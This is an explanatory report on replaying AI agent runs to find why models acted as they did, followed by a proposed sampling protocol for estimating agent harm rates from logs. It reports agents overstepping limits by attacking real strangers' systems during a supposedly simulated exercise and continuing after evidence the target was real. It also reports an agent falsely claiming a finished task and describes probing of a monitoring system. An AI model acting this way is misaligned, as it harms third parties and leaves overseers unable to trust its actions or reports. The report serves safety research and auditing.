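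That contrast doesn't prove bias by itself, because the original model's instructions said that everything was simulated, and such exercises often contain realistic details. Someone who knew this could reasonably take a genuine-looking web page to be part of the exercise, while someone who saw only the page would call it real. To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic had to change the evidence and see whether they acted differently.

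### Replaying a run to test its causes

Researchers can replay a run by cutting its log off at a chosen point and having the model continue from there. They do this many times with the original log and many times with one thing in it changed. If the model takes the harmful action much less often after the change, whatever they changed probably influenced that action. In Anthropic's longer replays, a second model simulated the replies from the agent's tools, and another model judged whether the agent had repeated the harmful action.

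Physicians can't do anything like this with a patient. Replays can also show whether an outcome was typical, which a single patient's history cannot.

Anthropic replayed the run in which the research model had stopped on its own. Each replay started from about the point where the model had recognised a real company's name, and let it take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5 percent of the replays, so the good behaviour that had encouraged Anthropic in July may have been luck.

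If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if a model that continues at first tends to keep continuing, it might never stop, which would make the 5.5 percent more worrying. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also replaced the real company in what the research model saw with a made-up one, and the model never stopped. Anthropic then wrote different opening sentences for the model's next piece of reasoning. With a neutral sentence, the model stopped in 14 percent of replays. When Anthropic wrote that the target was real, the model stopped in every replay, and when it wrote that the target was simulated, the model stopped in none. This is good evidence that the model's conclusion about its surroundings affected its behaviour.

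Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. Shortly before the model committed itself to the attack, Anthropic added clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright that it was dealing with a real system on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays. This result seriously weakened the July explanation, because if a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, strong evidence against that belief should have changed what the model did.

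Timing mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model could deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 40 percent when it came three steps earlier, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

The instructions had also given the models no easy way to end the exercise. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model did so every time, within four steps of losing its original target. In the real run, the model had gone on to attack strangers' systems after losing its target.

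Together, these results suggest that several changes could have prevented the same incident, including a way to quit, a timely reminder, a clear statement that the target was real, or a working barrier to the internet. Replays can show that each change makes a difference, but not which one to call the cause. The incidents can be described as an operational failure, because the barrier was missing, or as an alignment failure, because of how the models behaved without it. The replays support the second description more than Anthropic had expected in July, but they don't make the first one wrong.

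### Limits of replay

The invented tool replies in a replay may differ from what real systems would have sent, and an inserted sentence may change the model's behaviour because it looks odd rather than because of what it says. Most of these replays also started partway through a run, after the model had begun to misbehave, so they show less about why the misbehaviour began. And people could not check all of the grading models' judgements. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between replays than in any single percentage. The 5.5 percent figure may be too high or too low, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a change from 14 to 100 percent.

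Replay also serves a different purpose from the Harvard causation score. Replays help to explain why an agent took an action, but they don't show whether the action hurt anyone. In Anthropic's incidents, the logs left little doubt that the models had entered other people's systems. In Dana's case, replays could show whether clearer instructions would have saved the accounts, but a reviewer would have to ask a restaurant whether it stopped ordering because its account had vanished.

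Outsiders would need access to the same models to repeat this work, and some of Anthropic's were never public. The company has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to its logs and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, with an initial term of eight weeks and an option to extend it.

METR does not appear to have published the findings of its incident investigation by early December 2026, so the only published account so far of why Anthropic's models acted as they did comes from Anthropic. METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work since the agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report from August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026)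 concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's August investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face dealt with OpenAI's agents.

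## How a harm rate could be estimated from agent logs

The log reviews of 2026 found real cases of harm, but they couldn't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, largely because nobody drew a random sample from a defined set of runs. Pinterest already uses random sampling to measure a different kind of harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates every day what share of the content its users see breaks its rules.

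Pinterest's software draws a random sample that favours posts that many people saw or that a risk model scored as suspicious. Every post can be selected, even one without a risk score. A language model labels the sample, and the software weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The company has run the system for over a year, and its estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

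Agents are harder to assess than pictures, because a reviewer can see when a picture breaks the rules, but the damage from an agent's run may be outside the log. The illustrative protocol below, which no one has used, combines random sampling with the lessons of chart review.

### Choosing the runs

Suppose the company behind Dana's agent wants to know how often the agent harms business customers. It decides to study all 1,000,000 runs that paying businesses started in one month. It leaves out its own test and training runs, which could hardly have hurt a customer and would make the rate look lower.

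Chart-review teams set similar limits. In *Design of a retrospective patient record study* (2007), Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues planned a review of 8,400 Dutch hospital records. They left out obstetrics and psychiatry because they thought their method didn't suit those specialties.

The company also has to decide whether to count runs, sessions or tasks. A run is the closest match to a hospital stay. Counting tasks would hide the fact that an agent can do the same task safely in one run and cause harm in another. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a test in which an agent passed one task in all 32 attempts but did damage in four of them.

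Each harm event should count once, toward the run that caused it. If Dana's agent deletes accounts and needs three more runs to restore them, only the run that deleted them counts as harmful. Counting the same injury in several hospital stays had raised the Australian rate.

The company should draw its sample from a full list of runs, not from the logs it still has. Zegers and colleagues drew admissions from the hospitals' information systems instead of the archives, so they could tell when a record was missing. If the company draws its sample daily, before anyone knows how the runs turned out, it can keep those logs for months and delete the rest on its usual schedule. This avoids the bias of keeping only suspicious logs.

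### Defining a harm event

The company can adapt the three tests for an adverse event. A person, organisation or system must have been damaged, the damage must reach a minimum severity, and the agent's action or failure to act must more likely than not have caused the damage.

The minimum harm to count might be an hour of repair work, a loss of $100, or the disclosure of private information. Without a minimum, reviewers would count every annoyance, and nine tenths of the breakdowns in the study of coding agents led only to lost effort or trust for developers. But a high minimum leaves out most of what customers care about. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill, defines a "critical safety incident" by events such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model, so the deletion of Dana's customers would not qualify.

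Kirgis and colleagues argue that organisations that use agents know best which failures matter in their work, so the company should ask customers like Dana where to set the minimum. It should also publish separate figures for minor and serious harm, because the Australian and American studies differed mainly in their counts of minor injuries.

The company then needs a discovery window, the period after a run within which harm must come to light to be counted. Zegers and colleagues allowed 12 months. Ninety days might be a reasonable compromise for an agent, since a longer window finds more harm but delays the result.

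### Screening and judging the logs

An AI model screens all 1,000,000 logs for a fixed list of signs. These might include deleting data that the agent didn't create, sending money or messages to outsiders, retrying an action that a safeguard had blocked, and reporting success without a result to support it. As with Harvard's 18 criteria, the screen only detects events, and experts judge what caused them.

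Reviewers apply concrete signs of possible harm more consistently than subjective ones. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2019), Dutch nurses screened 100 records twice. Agreement between the two rounds (kappa) averaged 0.46 for objective criteria, such as a return to the operating room, and 0.28 for subjective ones. The nurses applied the catch-all "other patient complication" to 5 records in the first round and 27 in the second.

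Two experts then independently read each sampled run and give it a causation score. As in the Harvard study, the scores must average at least 4 for the run to count as harm, and a third expert settles disagreements. The experts can also answer that they can't judge from the log. The company should publish how often they give this answer, because some of those runs will have been harmful.

The experts shouldn't know whether the screen flagged a run. Physicians in the Harvard study knew that every record they received had screened positive, which may have made them expect an injury. Klein and colleagues gave their records new numbers so that nurses couldn't look up the earlier results. The company can also renumber its runs and mix flagged and unflagged ones. It should choose experts who have never worked for it, as the Dutch study kept reviewers away from hospitals where they had worked.

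A second pair of experts should reread a random selection of runs, including some that the first pair judged harmless, to measure how much the experts agree. Zegers and colleagues planned for a second pair of physicians to reread 120 records.

### Following up and publishing the manual

Chart reviewers often missed harm that appeared late. To catch it, the company's reviewers contact customers after 90 days and check backups, payment records and complaints. They do this for every run that might have caused harm and for a random sample of the runs that look harmless. Dana can tell them which of the 412 accounts belonged to real restaurants, and they can check her answer against her backup.

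Finally, the company publishes its definitions, forms, training cases and decisions on hard cases. The Dutch team gave reviewers a manual and regularly updated a list of answers to their questions. A public method lets others repeat the work. For example, the 2025 paper *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events* followed the two-stage record review that the World Health Organization recommends.

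The manual should also state the study's purpose, because experts who think they are looking for catastrophes might overlook a deleted customer list, just as physicians in a malpractice study may overlook a mild infection.

### A worked estimate

The screen flags 20,000 of the 1,000,000 runs. Experts read 2,000 of the flagged runs and 5,000 of the others, all chosen at random.

| | Flagged runs | Unflagged runs | All runs |
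|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the month | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Runs that experts read | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Harm events confirmed | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Runs that each reading represents | 10 | 196 | |
| Estimated harm events | 1,000 | 196 | 1,196 |
| 95 percent range | 820 to 1,210 | 5 to 1,090 | |

The calculation is the one the Harvard team used to correct for its extra surgical records:

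estimated events = (flagged runs × share harmful in the flagged sample) + (unflagged runs × share harmful in the unflagged sample)

The estimated rate is 1,196 in 1,000,000, or about 0.12 percent. The screen caught an estimated 1,000 of the 1,196 events, so its sensitivity is about 84 percent.

The experts read one in ten of the flagged runs but only one in 196 of the others, so dividing the 101 confirmed events by the 7,000 readings would give a rate of 1.4 percent, which is twelve times too high.

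A poor screen makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about a similar method, which groups a model's answers by the model's confidence in them and has people check some from each group. That estimate is valid because people choose the answers at random within each group and weight the groups by size.

The paper also calculates what the checked answers would establish without random sampling. Here, the experts would know that 101 runs were harmful and 6,899 were not, but they would know nothing about the other 993,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 99.3 percent. Random sampling makes a narrower estimate possible.

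### One event that counts for 196

Suppose the single event among the unflagged runs involved an agent that a shop had asked to renew its web address. The agent reported that it had done so, but the payment never went through, and the shop's website went down a week later. The log contained no error message, and the screen did not flag the run.

This one event adds 196 to the estimate. If the experts had drawn a different 5,000 runs, they might easily have found none or three, which would have added 0 or 588. The true number of harm events in the unflagged runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 1,090. The screen's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent to over 99 percent, even if the estimate of 1,000 events in the flagged runs is correct.

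The experts could also have confirmed the event by mistake. If two experts together wrongly confirm only one harmless run in 5,000, we would still expect one such event from error alone. The shop's outage is convincing because reviewers can check it outside the log.

Reading more of the unflagged runs would narrow the range, but slowly. If the experts read 50,000 and found 10 events, the estimate would still be 196, with a range of about 95 to 360. Splitting the unflagged runs by risk, as Pinterest does, and reading more of those that the screen had nearly flagged would probably narrow the range with less reading.

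Hospital researchers have done the same kind of check with far fewer records. Klein and colleagues had a committee of specialists read 50 records that nurses had flagged and 50 that they had not. The unflagged records contained seven adverse events, although the second round of screening would have flagged five of them. After scaling up from the sample to 2,182 deaths, the team reported a sensitivity of 92 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 90 to 94. That interval is much too narrow for a sample of 100. The team seems to have calculated it as if the committee had read all 2,182 records.

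*Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* included a larger check of unflagged records. Its researchers found 4 drug injuries in 164 records without a warning sign and 138 in the 316 records with one, so the screen's sensitivity was 97 percent. Injuries were common in both hospital studies, so even a small sample of unflagged records could reveal some. Harm may be rarer in agent logs, in which case the same check might require reading thousands of them.

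### Counting only serious harm

The company might decide to count only serious harm, such as permanent loss of data or a loss of more than $10,000. Dana's case would then no longer count, because she restored her customer data from a backup in an afternoon. The shop's case wouldn't count either, because its website was back the next day.

Of the 100 events in the flagged sample, 15 were serious. Counting only serious events lowers the flagged estimate from 1,000 to 150. Another company with an equally safe agent could report nearly seven times as much harm from its flagged runs just by counting minor events too. The published Australian and American injury rates differed by almost as large a factor.

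The experts found no serious events among the 5,000 unflagged runs they reviewed, but there could be as many as 720 among all 980,000 unflagged runs. The true number of serious events might be several times the estimate of 150. Smaller tests have the same weakness. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, an agent did no damage in eight attempts at each of several tasks, which is compatible with it doing damage in up to 37 percent of attempts at any one of them.

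### What would have happened without the agent

Physicians have some idea of how a disease usually develops, so they can ask whether a patient did worse than expected. Reviewers of agent logs have no comparable baseline. If an agent edits a program that was already unreliable and the program crashes the next day, they may not know whether it would have crashed without the edit.

But the medical baseline is far from precise. Zegers and colleagues point out that most people are already ill when a hospital injures them, which makes the effects of treatment hard to separate from those of disease. A database is usually intact before an agent deletes part of it, so many agent cases will be easier to judge than Mrs Doyle's abscess was.

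Reviewers can also test some of the harder cases. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), auditors of an agent that drafted marketing campaigns replayed its flagged actions in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where the actions had no real effect. For the crashed program, reviewers could restore the version from before the run and see whether it crashes without the agent's edit.

Failures to act will remain difficult to judge, because reviewers have to decide what the agent should have done. The manual can set a rule, for example that an agent is responsible for a task it accepted and said it had finished. This rule would cover the unpaid web address, but two companies could reasonably choose different rules.

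### Harm that never reaches the log

Harm that is not visible in the log is a more serious problem for the estimate. Suppose reviewers follow up a random sample of unflagged runs that the experts had judged harmless, and find that 2 in 1,000 led to such harm. That would add about 1,960 events for the month, more than the original estimate of 1,196.

Follow-up can correct for harm to customers who reply and know what happened, but it reveals little about harm to strangers whose private details an agent sent to the wrong person. The company should therefore present its figure as a rate of detectable harm. Dutch researchers accepted a similar limit. Some hospitals kept outpatient records in too many places for the team to collect them, so the team expected to underestimate the injury rate.

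### Agents that change within months

The Harvard study reported on care that was seven years old, but its results were still useful because hospitals change slowly. A company, by contrast, may replace its agent before the 90-day discovery window closes.

The company can review a small sample of runs every month and record which version of the agent produced each one. But 7,000 readings over twelve months is only about 580 a month, which would turn up about eight harm events a month among the flagged runs and one a year among the unflagged runs. With so few events, the company would notice if harm suddenly tripled, but not if a new version were 20 percent safer.

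The company would also have to check whether a change in the harm rate came from the agent or from its reviewers. When Pinterest's estimate jumps, Dobi and colleagues have the model label the same posts again and send the ones that most affect the estimate to human specialists. The company could mix some old logs into each new batch. If reviewers find more harm in those logs than they did the first time, their standards have probably shifted.

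### Enough experts to read the logs

If each reading takes half an hour, two experts would need a combined 7,000 hours for the sample, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Logs of agents that worked for a whole day would take much longer to read. The experts also need to understand the work the agents were doing, such as accounting or network security.

Estimating a harm rate this way would take a lot of effort, but medical researchers have managed a similar amount. The Dutch study used 66 nurses and 55 physicians to review 8,400 records over about 14 months. Most of the physicians had recently retired, and 18 specialists answered questions outside the reviewers' own fields. A company that processes a million runs a month could probably afford a comparable review.

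Language models could do part of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that using a model reduced the cost of labelling to less than a tenth and made it about 15 times faster, with decisions similar in quality to people's. They compared the model's results with the majority view of three human reviewers before relying on it.

A model can save experts time by finding relevant passages in a long log, but experts should still confirm each harm event. Harm from the company's agent is even rarer than the blood clots in Calgary, where most of the cases the model flagged were false positives.

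### Reviewers that share the agent's blind spots

An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, especially if both use the same model. Adding more copies of the reviewer then does little good. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from safety engineering to show this:

share missed by all reviewers = s + (1 − s) × q^k

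Here s is the share of faults that every reviewer misses because of a shared blind spot, q is the chance that a single reviewer misses any other fault, and k is the number of reviewers. If s is 20 percent and q is 30 percent, one reviewer misses 44 percent of the faults. Three reviewers together miss 22 percent, and a thousand would still miss 20 percent.

Using different models adds only limited independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent judgement as two judges would. People might also attack or mislead an AI reviewer. METR reports that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026 and found several new weaknesses.

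The two-group estimate protects against shared blind spots as long as people read the unflagged runs. If the screen always misses one kind of harm, some of those cases will be in the unflagged sample, where experts may find them. The experts are much less likely to find them if they start from an AI summary that omits the same harm, so they should read unflagged logs without one.

Human experts will still miss some of what the AI misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that programs written independently by different people often fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, an accountant and another model might both miss an agent's subtle accounting error.

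### Companies that control the logs

A company could choose which logs outsiders see, or end a study that was going badly. Access can also be limited, as it was in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They looked mainly at one week in July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

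Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a US federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

The Dutch researchers also needed permission from each hospital's governing board and medical staff. Random sampling makes such an arrangement more trustworthy because outsiders can choose the records. The company could give auditors a numbered list of all its runs, and the auditors could draw 7,000 numbers at random and ask for those logs. They would count any log the company couldn't produce as missing. They could also compare the list with billing records to see whether the company had left any runs out.

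Several proposals would give auditors more access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logs and incident records among the material a company's own auditors should see, and considers using outside specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent experts to check companies' safety claims using non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, and its audits would cover AI systems that companies use only internally. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, August 2026) reported that state and federal lawmakers in the US were also proposing outside auditors.

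The Decoder reports that in July 2026 METR proposed that companies systematically log incidents involving AI agents and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The researchers could read complete transcripts, run the models and interview staff. This would help to explain serious incidents, but estimating a harm rate would also require a random sample of ordinary runs.

Even auditors with access to the logs may not be able to publish the harm rate they find. Pinterest has explained how it measures harmful content every day, but it keeps the actual rates for sensitive policies confidential. An agreement with an AI company should settle in advance what the auditors may publish.

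### Comparing two developers

Suppose a second developer follows the same steps and reports a harm rate of 0.42 percent, compared with the first developer's 0.145 percent. The second developer's agent could still be safer, because it may do riskier work.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate in low-risk tasks | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Harm rate in high-risk tasks | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Share of runs that are high-risk | 10% | 50% |
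| Overall harm rate | 0.145% | 0.42% |
| Rate if 30% of runs were high-risk | 0.335% | 0.268% |

B's agent has a lower harm rate in both kinds of task, but its overall rate is almost three times as high. To compare the agents fairly, the developers have to sort tasks into the same risk groups, publish a rate for each group, and weight both agents' rates by the same mix of tasks, as in the last row.

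They also need to agree on the rules that differed between the Australian and American studies, including how sure reviewers must be about the cause and whether one harm event can count more than once. Using the same minimum severity, discovery window and follow-up is just as important. Follow-up affects the count because a developer that phones its customers will find more harm than one that waits for complaints.

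The harm rate also depends on how long the runs are. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models an agent that keeps trying until it finishes, stops safely or does something outside its permitted scope. Suppose that on each attempt the agent has a 1 percent chance of finishing and a 1 percent chance of overstepping its scope, and otherwise continues. It would overstep in about 9 percent of runs if allowed 10 attempts, and in about 32 percent if allowed 50. Developers should therefore report how many attempts or hours of work their runs allowed.

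The harm rate also depends on customers' safeguards. Suppose one agent tries to overstep in 2 percent of its runs and safeguards stop half of those attempts, while another tries in 10 percent and safeguards stop nine in ten. Both succeed in 1 percent of runs, so their harm rates could be the same even though the second agent tries five times as often. Bouke examined 102 published evaluations of agent safety and found that none reported everything needed to separate an agent's tendency to overstep from the effect of safeguards over repeated attempts.

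The developers' logs have to be equally complete, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend common formats. Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose that each important record show whether the software finished recording, which population the record came from and what it left out. They describe a company whose software saved copies of public web pages. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because their copies might be incomplete, and 74 of those copies had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A digital signature can show that nobody changed such a record, but not that the record is complete.

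Even if two developers use identical rules, one's team of experts might find more harm than the other's. The developers could test this by giving both teams the same few hundred logs, half from each company, with the names removed. Unbeck and colleagues did a similar test with hospital records. If one team finds twice as many harm events in the same logs, a twofold difference between the developers' published rates could be due entirely to the reviewers.
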